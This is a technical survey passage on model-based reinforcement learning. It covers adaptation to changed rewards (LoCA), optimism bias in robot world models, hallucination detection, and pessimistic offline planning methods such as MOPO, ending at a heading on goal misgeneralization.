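The local change adaptation (LoCA) experiments, adapted from tests of planning in humans and rodents, examine whether an agent can use its model to work out the consequences of a changed reward. van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, introduced the setup. The environment has two goals, T1 and T2, far apart. Around T1 is a zone that the agent cannot leave once it has entered. Training has three phases:

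| Phase | Reward at T1 | Reward at T2 | Where the agent starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | Anywhere |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | Only in the zone around T1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Anywhere |

In the second phase, the agent can learn only that T1 is now worth less. If its model of everything else is still accurate, it can work out from this that T2 is the better target from almost anywhere. It should then head for T2 from the start of the third phase.

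The LoCA regret measures how far an agent falls short of a perfect planner with an accurate model, which has a regret of 0 even if it learned the model slowly. At regular intervals in the third phase, the experimenters test how often the agent reaches T2. They multiply the share of failures in each test by the number of training steps between tests and add up the results.

On Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, MuZero's best regret was about 2,240 steps, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa(λ), a standard method without a world model. MuZero's model was therefore useful, but MuZero did not adapt immediately, and doubling the number of simulations per decision made little difference.

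van Seijen and colleagues found a possible explanation in a small grid world. They compared models that predict one, two or five steps ahead when told only the first action. The later actions come from whatever policy the agent was following, so the prediction depends on that policy. The regret was 1,680 for the one-step model, 24,870 for the two-step model and 34,770 for the five-step model. In the multi-step models, the old goal really was part of the dynamics, because they had learned where an agent pursuing that goal tends to end up.

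MuZero's dynamics network takes every action as an input, so it does not have exactly this fault, but its value targets depend on the policy it was following. In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) also suspect that, because MuZero updates values only for states it has visited, the lower reward at T1 may not affect its values for other states until it visits them. Neither explanation has been tested directly on MuZero.

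Wan and colleagues also simplified the setup by starting agents from all over the environment when testing them in the second phase. In their grid world, two model-based agents that failed to adapt did worse than Sarsa(λ), which kept going to T1 and collecting the reduced reward of 1. The two model-based agents mostly moved back and forth and earned no reward.

### Stale rewards and forgotten ones

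Wan and colleagues then tested PlaNet and DreamerV2 on Reacher, in which a two-part arm must touch one of two targets. Both agents learned the first phase but failed the second. PlaNet's failure is especially informative because its planner only adds up predicted rewards, with no value function or policy prior that could preserve the old goal.

The predicted rewards were wrong. Both agents train their world models on a replay buffer, a store of past experience. If the buffer kept its recordings from the first phase, many of them still showed a reward of 4 at T1, so the model overestimated the new reward there. In a later experiment with DreamerV2, the prediction settled at about 2.5, still above the reward of 2 at T2. If the experimenters cleared the buffer at the start of the second phase, the model learned the correct reward at T1 but forgot the rewards everywhere else. This problem, called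 catastrophic forgetting, often occurs when neural networks train only on new data.

Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, solved both problems by changing which recordings the buffer deletes:

1. During early random exploration, a network learns features in which states one action apart are close together.
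2. When the agent records a new experience, the buffer finds the stored states close to the new one.
3. If there are too many of them, it deletes the oldest.

New experience at T1 thus replaces old experience at T1 but not the recordings of T2. With this buffer, PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a simpler model-based agent all came close to the best possible return in the second phase. On Mountain Car, the simpler agent's buffer held about 30,000 samples, compared with 4.5 million in the best ordinary buffer.

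PlaNet and DreamerV2 train on sequences, so deleting single moments would leave gaps. The method instead erases the outdated reward label and keeps the surrounding images and actions for training the dynamics. Correcting the reward data and sampling more evenly across the environment were therefore enough.

Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, isolated the reward predictor more completely. They divided it into separate parts, one for each region with a different reward. When the reward at T1 changed, their method froze the encoder, the dynamics and the other reward parts, and retrained only the part for T1. PlaNet and Dreamer adapted even faster than with the improved buffer, so the dynamics learned under the old reward were good enough for the new one.

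The LoCA failures of PlaNet and DreamerV2 are thus mainly failures to learn a new reward. An outdated reward prediction counts as a wrong goal only if the reward predictor is considered part of the goal. A planner given its new reward as a formula has no reward predictor to update, so these failures do not show that it would keep pursuing the old goal.

The successful fixes could also have failed if T1 and T2 had started with the same reward. Their rewards differed from the start, so even training only on reward and value favored representing them differently. If both had been worth 2 in the first phase, a model trained this way could have given them the same representation without any error in value. Lowering the reward at T1 would then have lowered the predicted reward at T2 as well, and retraining the reward predictor could not have separated them.

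## Does the training data leave a goal in the model?

Without any reward, the training data can still leave a goal in the model, in the sense that the model tends to predict the outcome the demonstrators wanted, even for actions that would not produce it. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) points out that robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so a model can achieve a low training error by predicting success. Recent tests found this optimism bias in several robot world models, though it varies greatly between tasks, and some models make other kinds of error instead.

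### One action per situation

A value-trained model can merge two states because it can minimize its loss without telling them apart. Similarly, a model trained on demonstrations can ignore actions because it can fit its data without knowing what the actions do.

Suppose every recording of a robot arm reaching for a cup shows the gripper closing firmly and then the cup rising. One model learns that a firm grip lifts the cup, while another learns that cups rise once a gripper surrounds them. Both predict every recording correctly, but if a planner tries a loose grip, the second model still predicts that the cup will rise.

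Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, prove this for a simplified model that predicts only success or failure. Let f(x, a) be the predicted chance of success for action a in situation x, and suppose the recordings contain only one action, π(x), for each situation. Now define

h(x) = f(x, π(x))

This predictor does not take the action as input, but it agrees with f on every recording, so the two have the same training error. The data include the situation but not the alternative action.

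Adding a failing action in the same situation changes this. A predictor that ignores actions must give both attempts the same chance of success, p, so its loss on the pair is

−log p − log(1 − p)

The smallest possible value is 2 log 2, or about 1.39, at p = 0.5. A predictor that uses the action can bring the loss close to 0, so training now favours learning what the action does.

The proof shows that a model could ignore actions, not that trained networks do. Demonstrators vary their movements, and a network may apply what it learned in one situation to another. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, propose a milder version, in which the model combines an expectation based on the scene with evidence from the action:

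p(video | scene, action) ∝ prior(video | scene) × residual(video | scene, action)

For example, if the scene favours success by 20 to 1 and the action favours failure by 5 to 1, the model predicts success with odds of 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

### An earlier kind of optimism

*Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) described a related fault in models that merge the policy and the dynamics. These models treat states, actions and rewards as one sequence and predict each item from the earlier ones, much as a language model predicts words. A search then keeps the sequences with the highest return, even though an agent can choose only its actions, not how the world responds to them.

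In an example from Villaflor and colleagues, one action leads to a reward of 10 or −10 with equal probability, and another leads to 6 or 4. The second action is better on average, earning 5 rather than 0. But a search for the sequence with the highest return picks the first, because it can lead to 10. They therefore trained separate models of the policy and the world, which let their planner choose the behaviour with the best worst case. Here that is the second action, which earns at least 4.

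The sequence model in this example predicts every outcome correctly. The error is in the search, which treats good luck as something the agent can choose. A robot world model with optimism bias predicts the wrong outcome, so the search would go wrong even if it handled chance properly.

### Failing actions scored as successes

Xu and colleagues tested four released models from two families. Cosmos Policy predicts actions, future images and a value that estimates whether the task will succeed. Ctrl-World predicts video from actions. In one test on a Cosmos Policy model for the two-armed robot ALOHA, they froze the actions, reversed their order or opened both grippers. None of these edits changed the predicted value by as much as 0.01.

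That test did not check what the edited actions would do, so for the main experiments they created failures with known outcomes. They altered the actions in successful demonstrations from some point onward, for instance by loosening the grip, releasing the object early or tilting the wrist. Then they executed each altered sequence and recorded whether it still succeeded. On LIBERO-Goal, one of four suites of simulated tasks in the LIBERO benchmark, this gave them 484 failures and 1,196 successes.

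The released model gave 79% of the failing actions a value above 0.5, which counts as a predicted success. Its average value was 0.601 for failing actions and 0.603 for the successful actions paired with them.

To repair the model, they used a method they call CureWM, which fine-tunes it on executed sequences of the same kind, made from other LIBERO-Goal demonstrations. CureWM added 242 failures and 580 successes to the official training data, without changing the architecture or the loss. The table compares it with a baseline trained for the same number of steps on the official data alone. Separation measures how well the value distinguishes successes from failures, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. False alarms are successes that the model scored as failures.

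| Suite | Failures scored as successes, baseline | With CureWM | Separation, baseline | With CureWM | False alarms, baseline | With CureWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 79.5% | 30.2% | 0.495 | 0.743 | 31.0% | 38.0% |
| Spatial | 64.0% | 47.7% | 0.522 | 0.629 | 36.3% | 35.0% |
| Object | 53.8% | 37.4% | 0.466 | 0.587 | 57.4% | 59.4% |
| LIBERO-10 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0.483 | 0.493 | 99.1% | 99.4% |

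In three more CureWM training runs, the model still scored between 38% and 43% of the Goal failures as successes. In the main run, its average value for failing actions fell to 0.300 while its average for successful ones stayed near 0.6, so it had not simply lowered its values for all actions. False alarms rose mainly for tilted wrists, from 35% to 68%.

The repair also helped somewhat on Spatial and Object, although the added sequences came only from Goal. It did not help on LIBERO-10, where the model scored nearly every attempt as a failure before and after. Optimism of 2.5% would look excellent if the false alarms were not also reported. The same model can thus be optimistic about one set of tasks and pessimistic about another, which a general expectation of success does not explain.

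The released model may also have memorized how particular demonstrations end. All but 53 of the 484 Goal failures came from demonstrations that were also in the official training data. The model scored about 86% of those failures as successes, but only 26% of the other 53. However, those 53 failures came from only three demonstrations, so differences between tasks could also explain the gap.

### Which failures help

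The official data already included 300 failed attempts among 2,000 records, so the model's trouble was not a complete lack of failures. Xu and colleagues trained one model with 140 added failures by the robot's own policy and another with 140 from altered demonstrations, keeping the number per task the same. The average value of successful actions exceeded that of failing ones by 0.014 in the first model and by 0.124 in the second. Training on the policy's failures had lowered the values of both successful and failing actions.

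This agrees with the argument about one action per situation, since an altered demonstration begins the same way as a success and a policy's failure usually does not. But the comparison is biased towards the altered demonstrations, because the test failures were made with the same kinds of alteration. Failures by a policy may still be useful. *WorldGuide* (2026) collects them from partly trained policies, which tend to fail at critical moments, for example by releasing an object too early.

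Xu and colleagues also repaired Ctrl-World for a real robot arm that picks up a cup and places it elsewhere. They counted a prediction as optimistic if its final images were closer to a recording of the success than to one of the actual failure. After training on successful demonstrations alone, the model made optimistic predictions for 27 of 30 failing sequences. With CureWM, it made them for about 10.

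The image measure seems to overstate the bias. Three people judged predictions for 15 of the failing sequences without seeing the real outcomes. By majority vote, 8 of the unrepaired model's predictions showed a success, compared with 13 by the image measure. For the repaired model, the vote found 0 and the image measure found 6. CureWM also had more training data, with 145 trajectories compared with 31 for the model trained on successes. Repairing the model for the cup did not help it with picking up a cube, which needed its own examples of failure.

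There is no good evidence yet that the repair improves control. Average task success on LIBERO was about 97% for both the baseline and CureWM, which left little room for improvement. In RoboCasa, a set of simulated household tasks, a model repaired with altered grasps opened a drawer in 17 of 30 trials, compared with 28 for the released model. Longer training brought the repaired model back up to 26. Using the predicted value to choose among several proposed actions gave no clear benefit either.

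A small experiment on Push-T was slightly more encouraging. *Learning Visual Feature-Based World Models via Residual Latent Action* (2026) reports that a world model predicted success for noisy actions that actually failed, and that adding 8,000 failed trajectories to its training data reduced this error. The average success rate of policies trained inside the model rose from 17.3% to 18.5%, but the difference is smaller than the reported spread.

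### How common is the bias?

MiraBench is a benchmark that tests 12 configurations of world models. It defines optimism bias as

OB = average of Y(predicted video), over actions that really lead to failure

where Y is 1 if the video shows the task succeeding and 0 if it does not. The benchmark reports 100 minus this percentage as failure preservation. These are some of the results:

| Model | Tasks completed with normal instructions or actions | Failure preservation |
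|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo, 2 billion parameters | 14% | 48.7 |
| The same, after training on GR-1 robot data | 92% | 23.1 |
| DreamDojo, 14 billion parameters | 18% | 12.8 |
| The same, after training on GR-1 robot data | 92% | 12.8 |
| Wan2.2 | 92% | 56.4 |
| Wan2.1 | 58% | 87.2 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that training on mostly successful demonstrations improves ordinary predictions but weakens predictions of failure, and that using a larger model does not solve this problem. The drop from 48.7 to 23.1 supports the first conclusion, but the 14-billion-parameter model scored 12.8 both before and after the same kind of training.

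The scores also don't quite match the definition. An automated judge compares late frames of the videos predicted for the normal and altered actions, and decides whether the object is in roughly the same place and condition in both. A model that ignores actions therefore scores badly even if neither video shows a success. The larger DreamDojo model completed only 18% of tasks with normal actions, so predicted successes can hardly account for its measured bias of 87%.

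MiraBench also assumes that its altered actions always fail. When Xu and colleagues executed the same types of alterations in LIBERO-Goal, 71% of the sequences still succeeded. The robots and the strength of the alterations differ, but the result shows why altered actions need to be executed to check whether they fail. MiraBench is therefore better evidence that models respond too little to actions than that they tend to predict success. A good score can also mislead, because a model may get one by being unable to show the task succeeding at all. In one example, Wan2.1 could not show success even under the normal instruction.

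One of its cases shows a predicted success directly. A robot in a real recording tries to lift a milk carton and fails. Given the first frame and a text description that included the failure, Wan2.2 generated a video in which the robot lifts the carton cleanly. Yang and colleagues attribute the error to an expectation of success learned in training. But Wan2.2 was not trained on robot data, so this expectation cannot have come from robot demonstrations. The model may also have handled the word "failed" badly.

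Not every model shows the problem. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) presents generated videos that mostly show failing actions failing and successful ones succeeding, though its evidence for this is a selection of examples.

### Other errors, and how to predict them

A model can also miss a failure by predicting that nothing happens. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Happy Path*, tested five pretrained models on simulated grasps, many of them misaligned or mistimed, so that the gripper pushed, tilted or dropped the object. They compared each model's error in predicting the object's motion with the error from copying the first frame. The best model's error was only 10.4% lower, and two models did worse than the copy. Their predictions tended to leave the object near its starting position.

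Zhao and colleagues then trained three of the models on simulated successes and failures, with extra loss terms for the area around the contact and for the movement of points on the object's surface. This cut Cosmos3 Nano's object error by 28.2%, and by 35.0% for objects absent from the new training data. Its error in predicting how the outcomes of two actions differ fell by 43.3%. However, DreamDojo's object error rose from 9.57 to 11.62 after the same training.

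Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, attribute such errors mainly to gaps in the data. By hallucination they mean a prediction that looks plausible but departs from what would really happen. They trained a model with 350 million parameters, similar in design to Dreamer 4, on 200 simulated tasks, and found three kinds:

- The encoder turns an unfamiliar scene into a familiar one, for example by replacing a new maze's walls with those of a maze from training.
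- The model ignores the action. To test for this, they shuffle the actions among the recordings and measure how much the prediction error rises. If it rises by less than 10%, they count the actions as ignored.
- A long prediction drifts into impossible events, such as a ball jumping back into play after a point in Pong.

They also propose three warning signals that need no labels. The first decodes the predicted features into an image, encodes the image again and measures how much the features have changed. The second measures how much the prediction shifts during the last steps of generating it. The third measures how much predictions generated from different random noise disagree. They divide each signal by the usual amount of motion in the scene, since busy scenes raise all three. On 9,000 held-out sequences, each signal had a rank correlation of about 0.80 with the prediction error.

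But those sequences were recordings, and the tests by Tian and colleagues suggest that the signals may work less well on plans that a search has selected.

Hansen and Wang next compared sources of new data for ten unfamiliar tasks, using 50 trajectories per task from each source. A CEM planner scored 0.228 using models fine-tuned on data from random actions, 0.325 with data collected by seeking out likely hallucinations, and 0.362 with data from either expert policies or people playing freely. Expert data and free play were equally good for planning, but the model trained on free play relied more on the actions. Shuffling them multiplied its prediction error by 2.42, compared with 2.04 for the model trained on expert data.

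The planning test may have been unable to show this difference. Hansen and Wang note that such tests mainly measure a model's accuracy near goal-directed behaviour, which is what an expert's data contain. A model trained on free play could have an advantage under a new reward that calls for different behaviour, but Hansen and Wang did not test such a reward.

### Rewards that depend on failure

None of these studies swapped the reward, so any conclusion about reward swapping is an inference from their results. Optimism bias probably misleads a planner most when the new reward depends on what happens if the demonstrated task goes wrong.

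Suppose a robot learned its world model from recordings in which full cups of water always reach a shelf without spilling. The new reward gives 3 points for carrying a cup quickly and 1 for carrying it slowly, minus a penalty for spilling. The model predicts no spill for either plan, but the quick one actually spills 30% of the time and the slow one never does.

| Penalty for a spill | Quick plan, true average | Slow plan, true average | Quick plan, predicted | Slow plan, predicted |
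|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 100 | −27 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The planner chooses the quick plan in both rows. If an engineer saw the spills and made the penalty ten times larger, the planner would still choose it, because the penalty applies only to spills that the model predicts. A reward for emptying the cup would also fail. The model predicts that no plan spills any water, so the reward would not raise the score of a plan that actually does.

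The bias can also hurt under the old goal, since a loose grip may score as well as a firm one. But it does less harm if the planner keeps to actions like the demonstrators', which usually succeeded. A model that wrongly predicts that objects stay still would cause trouble under different rewards. For example, if the new goal were to leave a cup undisturbed, the planner would overrate plans that knock it over.

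The altered demonstrations that Xu and colleagues executed would allow a direct test. An experimenter could reward one of the recorded failures, such as a cup dropped short of its destination, and run the same planner with the model before and after the repair.

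## What keeps a planner close to its data, and what does that cost?

A planner stays close to its data if uncertain predictions lower a plan's score. This penalty protects the planner from many of the model's errors, but it also favours what the robot did while collecting the data, which may be wrong after a reward swap. Other remedies make the model accurate in more places, so the planner has less to avoid, but they require more data, a simulator or people's judgments.

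### Subtracting the uncertainty

MOPO, the offline method from the jumping-cheetah experiment, derives its penalty from the telescoping lemma. Let G(s, a) be how much more the model's predicted next state is worth, on average, than the real next state. Subtracting these errors from the rewards would give the true return exactly:

true return = sum over the predicted steps of γᵗ [ r(s, a) − γG(s, a) ]

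Nobody knows G, because it depends on the true values. Yu and colleagues therefore replace it with something at least as large. If rewards lie between 0 and r_max, no state is worth more than r_max/(1 − γ). A wrong prediction can then change the expected value by at most that amount times the total variation distance between the predicted and true next states. Suppose u(s, a) is an estimate of this distance that is never too low. The penalized reward is

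r(s, a) − λu(s, a), where λ = γ r_max/(1 − γ)

For every policy, the penalized rewards add up to no more than the true return, so a policy with a high penalized return has a true return at least as high.

The guarantee follows in two steps. Let U(π) be the discounted sum of u along the path that policy π takes in the model. The model may underrate π by up to λU(π), and the penalty subtracts another λU(π). The policy with the highest penalized return, π̂, scores at least as high as what remains, so for every policy π,

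true return of π̂ ≥ true return of π − 2λU(π)

With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, the λ in this proof is 99. A prediction that puts 1% of the probability in the wrong place is therefore penalized by 0.99, almost the maximum reward for a step. In practice, Yu and colleagues tune λ by hand, partly because they have no u that is guaranteed to be at least as large as the model's error.

Their u comes from an ensemble, a set of separately trained copies of the model. The copies should agree where the data show what happens next, but they are free to differ elsewhere. MOPO trains seven copies and keeps the five that best predict held-out transitions. Each copy outputs a bell curve over next states, and u is the widest spread among them. Yu and colleagues also tried penalizing the disagreement between the copies' average predictions, which earned about 11% less reward on both the jumping and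 the turning task.

### Why the estimate can fail where the planner goes

With the penalty in place, the planner ranks plans by

true return + (model error − penalty)

A planner that penalizes each plan by an estimate of its model error, u, favours plans whose errors are larger than their penalties. The optimizer's curse is weaker if u tracks the error well, but the search still selects plans for which u is too low.

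Copies of a network that share a design and a dataset can easily make the same mistake. Suppose the two-room robot never touched the wall while recording its data. Every copy might learn that a move east takes the robot east and confidently predict that it will pass through the wall, so the penalty on that plan would be close to zero. Earlier results also give reason for doubt, since MOPO's estimate predicted the true error poorly on the swapped tasks, and tests for unfamiliar inputs barely detected the adversarial plans on Wall and Cube. The round-trip check did better there, but it could also miss the error in the two-room example.

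MOPO may also make the opposite mistake and avoid a state whose dynamics the model has learned well, because the predicted spread grows wherever the world itself is unpredictable, however much data the model has.

### Cutoffs and pessimism

MOReL, which Kidambi and colleagues introduced in 2020 at about the same time as MOPO, uses a hard cutoff that ends an imagined trajectory and counts it as a failure when the uncertainty passes a threshold. Yu and colleagues argue that a soft penalty has the advantage of letting a policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states. Suppose a plan earns 1 point per step for 20 steps and only the fifth step is unfamiliar. A penalty of 3 leaves it with 17 points, but a cutoff at that step leaves it with 4 at most.

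A cutoff has an advantage over a penalty after a reward swap, because it rejects any plan that exceeds it, however large the new reward. A penalty of 3 hardly matters if the new reward gives 100 points per step and nobody adjusts λ.

Two other methods are pessimistic without estimating uncertainty. COMBO lowers the value function's estimates for simulated steps, as described earlier. RAMBO, by Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), trains the policy to increase its reward in the world model, and trains the model to reduce that reward while still fitting the recordings. The recordings keep the model's predictions accurate where there is plenty of data, but elsewhere the predictions shift toward bad outcomes.

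But "bad" here means bad for one reward. If RAMBO trained a model for reaching the far room, the model might predict that unfamiliar moves carry the robot away from it. Under the chaser reward, those predictions would be too optimistic. After a swap, an engineer would probably have to redo RAMBO's training, and would also have to replace COMBO's value function. If the reward is a known formula, MOPO's u depends only on the dynamics model, so the engineer can reuse it with the new reward after rescaling λ.

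### Discounting imagined successes

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, apply a penalty to robot policies that practise inside a video world model. They train a separate network to estimate how badly a generated clip departs from reality, using clips for which they know the real outcome. The reward for an imagined clip becomes

(1 − αH) × R

where R is the original reward, H is the network's score from 0 to 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The world model stays frozen.

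On 50 human-labelled clips, the score separated hallucinated clips from correct ones with an accuracy of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance. A standard measure of image quality scored 0.31, below chance, so a sharp picture is no evidence of a correct prediction. The clips came from recorded trajectories, and a policy that has learned to exploit the model may produce harder cases.

Practising in the world model with the penalty raised average success on three LIBERO suites from 48.7% to 63.7%. Most of this gain came from the practice, since the same system without the penalty reached 60.9%. The best penalty strength, α, varied across suites. With α = 0.3, the penalty helped on Spatial and Object but lowered success on Goal from 64.0% to 61.6%, while α = 1 raised it to 66.2%. Chen and colleagues suggest that too strong a penalty discards useful practice, while a penalty that is too weak lets bad clips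 mislead the policy. At α = 0.3, a completely hallucinated success still earns 70% of the reward, more than an accurately predicted failure.

### Training on the plans that go wrong

Penalties leave the model's errors in place. Parthasarathy and colleagues instead fine-tuned DINO-WM in two ways, mainly to help planners that follow gradients.

The online method runs the planner on recorded start and goal states, executes the planned actions in a simulator and trains the model on the outcomes. This supplies data from the states that the plans lead to, but it requires a simulator or a robot that can safely carry out bad plans.

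The adversarial method needs only the original recordings. It slightly changes each recorded action and its starting features in the direction that most increases the prediction error, but still trains the model to predict the recorded next state. That target is exactly right only if the changed inputs would have led to the same next state, so the method could in principle teach a model to respond too little to actions.

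These are the success rates with replanning:

| Task | Planner | Original model | Online | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | Gradient | 76% | 76% | 92% |
| Push-T | CEM | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Maze | Gradient | 68% | 88% | 94% |
| Maze | CEM | 90% | 96% | 98% |
| Two rooms | Gradient | 80% | 80% | 94% |
| Two rooms | CEM | 82% | 90% | 94% |

After adversarial training, the gradient planner matched or beat CEM using the original model, in about a tenth of the time. On Push-T, the original model had larger errors on planned actions than on expert ones, and both adversarial training and the online method reversed this. However, replanning hides some losses. When CEM had to follow a single plan in the maze, the online method lowered its success from 90% to 62%. Parthasarathy and colleagues did not change the type of goal, so it is unclear how well either method would work with unusual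 rewards.

*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy inside a video world model and updates the model after the policy has improved. The researchers first trained the world model on 1,500 attempts by the original policy. After the policy had practised inside it, they recorded 1,000 attempts by the improved policy, updated the model and continued the practice. Average success on LIBERO rose from 40.5% to 69.5%. Ordinary reinforcement learning with the same 2,500 attempts reached 44.6%.

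The source of the extra data mattered more than the amount. On two of the suites, Jiang and colleagues compared these training sets:

| Data for the world model | Average success of the policy |
|---|---|
| 1,500 attempts by the original policy | 75.8% |
| 2,500 attempts by the original policy | 77.5% |
| 1,500 by the original policy and 1,000 by the improved one | 82.5% |

Before the update, success inside the model kept rising while real success lagged behind, which is consistent with the policy exploiting the model. The update narrowed this gap. WoVR also starts some imagined attempts near the critical moment of a task, so that fewer errors build up before it. Without these starts, success fell from 82.5% to 79.7%.

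An update like this makes the model accurate in the states the current policy visits, so changing the goal may require collecting new attempts and updating the model again. CureWM's repairs were similarly specific.

### Asking which prediction looks real

People can often see that a prediction is impossible even if they could not demonstrate the correct behaviour. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, use such judgments to train the dynamics. An annotator sees two predicted transitions and picks the more realistic one. If the model gives them probabilities p(A) and p(B), training treats

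p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

as the predicted chance that the annotator picks A, and adjusts the model to fit the answers. For example, a model that gives passing through the wall a probability of 0.9 and stopping at it 0.1 predicts a 10% chance that the annotator will choose stopping. When the annotator does, training makes stopping more likely.

People have to be asked which robot's behavior is more realistic. If they are asked which robot did better at the task, they might prefer one that reached its goal by going through a wall, which would reinforce the world model's error.

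RENEW saves labels by requesting them mostly for states where an ensemble disagrees. In 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 labels raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the labels were spread evenly. On Sokoban, RENEW improved the pretrained model, while spreading labels evenly made it worse.

The labels in these experiments came from a program with access to the true dynamics, not from people, who would make mistakes. Preferences also carry little information: without pretraining, a model needed about a million labels to match one trained on 1,000 ordinary transitions. And RENEW would rarely select a wall for labeling if every copy of the model wrongly predicts that the robot can cross it. But its labels do not depend on any task, so a model repaired with them could in principle be used with any reward.

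### Learning during use

A robot can also correct its model while it works, since every action it takes shows what really happens. *JEPA-TTT* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested this on LeWM after changing the environment's dynamics, for instance by rotating the effect of actions in Push-T. After each step, the method stores what the robot saw and did, and it regularly trains the predictor on samples from this record. The encoder and a learned reward predictor stay frozen.

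Over 500 episodes, planning improved under all eight changes tested. The average task score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.267 to 0.678, and prediction error fell by 83%. The 0.678 uses the best of ten evaluations for each change, and the average over the whole period was 0.571. The improvement depended on keeping what the model had learned from one episode to the next. In a matched comparison, resetting the model after each episode lowered the best score from 0.729 to 0.289.

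Zhang and colleagues kept the reward the same and say their method is not designed for changes to it. It might still help after a swap if the new reward is given as a formula, because the robot would collect data wherever it went in pursuit of the new goal. But the first plans would be as vulnerable as before, and the robot would have to carry them out to learn from them.

Planning can improve after such updates without the model learning more about actions. Zou, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied AdaJEPA in *GOALPOST*. AdaJEPA takes one training step on recent prediction errors after each replan and resets the model after every episode. It raised success from 34.1% to 59.5% on a task of pushing differently shaped objects.

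They split the change in the model's predictions into two parts. One is a shift δ that is the same for all candidate plans, and the other is whatever differs between plans. When the cost is the distance to a goal, adding δ to every prediction is equivalent to moving the goal:

‖(z + δ) − goal‖² = ‖z − (goal − δ)‖²

Suppose two plans lead to predicted positions 4 and 7 along a line, and the goal is 5. The planner picks the first plan because it ends closer to the goal. If the robot has been ending up 2 short of its predictions, shifting them by −2 gives positions 2 and 5, and the planner picks the second plan. Aiming at 7 with the original predictions would have given the same result. Shifting every predicted position by the same amount can therefore change the planner's choice, whereas adding the same amount to every plan's score would not.

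Adding only the shift to the frozen model recovered 94% of AdaJEPA's gain. Removing it from the updated model erased the gain, leaving success 0.6 points below the frozen model's. Random shifts of the same size did not help. Across 32 settings with three world models, adding the shift always helped, and removing it erased most of the gain in 18. In the other 14, learning how outcomes differ between actions may have mattered too.

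The update did little to improve the model in general, as its error on separate recordings changed by −2% to +4%. Quadrupling the learning rate raised that error by 29% to 106% on the four main shapes, yet the planner's gain grew from 25.4 points to 29.9. Zou and colleagues show, in effect, that such updates can work by re-aiming the planner every time it replans. An engineer could not expect a model adapted this way to be more accurate for a different goal. JEPA-TTT may be different, since its updates accumulate and its error fell substantially on separate trajectories.

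### Exploring before the goal is known

Plan2Explore (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) rewards an agent for seeking out the model uncertainty that MOPO would avoid. An ensemble predicts the features of the next observation, and the agent's only reward is the disagreement between these predictions. The agent uses its world model to predict where disagreement is likely to be high, goes there and trains on the data it collects. Once given a task reward, it learns a policy for that task inside the model.

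The block-playing robot arm collected its data using the same principle, and Keller and colleagues' 24 exploration rewards include several derived from it. Their results in Craftax showed that exploration does not cover everything. The agent also has no reason to explore where the ensemble is wrong but has low uncertainty. On a real robot, an action with an unknown outcome may break something.

### What caution costs under a new goal

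The two-room robot shows what happens when a penalty meets a new goal. Its data come from a thousand trips through the door, and the new reward is distance from the chaser in the far room. Going north and then west, away from the door, really earns 13, and the model predicts this correctly. Going through the door earns 8. Assume that the model has no uncertainty about the doorway, but that the penalty λU for the plan leading away from it is P:

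| Penalty P | Score away from the door | Score through the door | True return of the chosen plan | Return that MOPO's bound guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 8 | 13 | 11 |
| 4 | 9 | 8 | 13 | 8 |
| 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

With a penalty of 6, the robot walks into the room with the chaser. It does so only because its data came from there, not because of a leftover value function or a wrong prediction. Under the old goal, the same penalty did no harm because the door was already the best choice.

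The penalty may still be worth having. If the model were wrong about the area west of the door and the true return there were 2, the penalty would have saved the robot 6 points. The data don't show which case is real.

MOPO's bound describes the same tradeoff for any reward. Let π* be the best policy for the new reward, and let U(π*) be the model's uncertainty along it. The planner's return is guaranteed to be at least the return of π* minus 2λU(π*), so the possible loss grows with that uncertainty. A new reward can increase the possible loss without any change to the model by making an unfamiliar policy the best one. Lowering λ by hand lets the planner follow that policy, but the guarantee no longer holds if λ is too low to cover the model's errors.

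The bound also implies that the planner will perform roughly as well as the policy that collected the data, because the model should have fairly low uncertainty about that behaviour. This is useful when the goal stays the same but may help little after a reward swap. When the ant had to run at 90 degrees to its original direction, the recorded runs averaged −902 under the new reward, and MOPO's return was still well below zero. MuZero's policy prior involves a similar trade-off, because it keeps the search where the model is accurate by favouring actions that suited the old goal.

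Broader data can avoid this trade-off. If the robot had also explored the area west of the door, U would be small there, and the planner could choose the plan worth 13 with the penalty still in place. But this requires more exploration, and preparing for every possible reward takes far more of it than preparing for a limited list of likely ones, which someone has to draw up before the robot starts exploring.

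## Is exploitation under a new reward a failure of goals or of capability?

Exploitation under a new reward is usually a failure of capability, as long as the reward is an explicit formula and no other part of the planner still depends on the old goal. The planner then pursues the goal the engineer gave it, but its world model mispredicts what its actions will do. If a value function, reward predictor or policy prior from the old task still helps to choose the plan, it is a failure of goals. The two failures can look alike, because a robot that skilfully carries out a mistaken plan looks as if it is pursuing a different goal.

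### How researchers define goal misgeneralization

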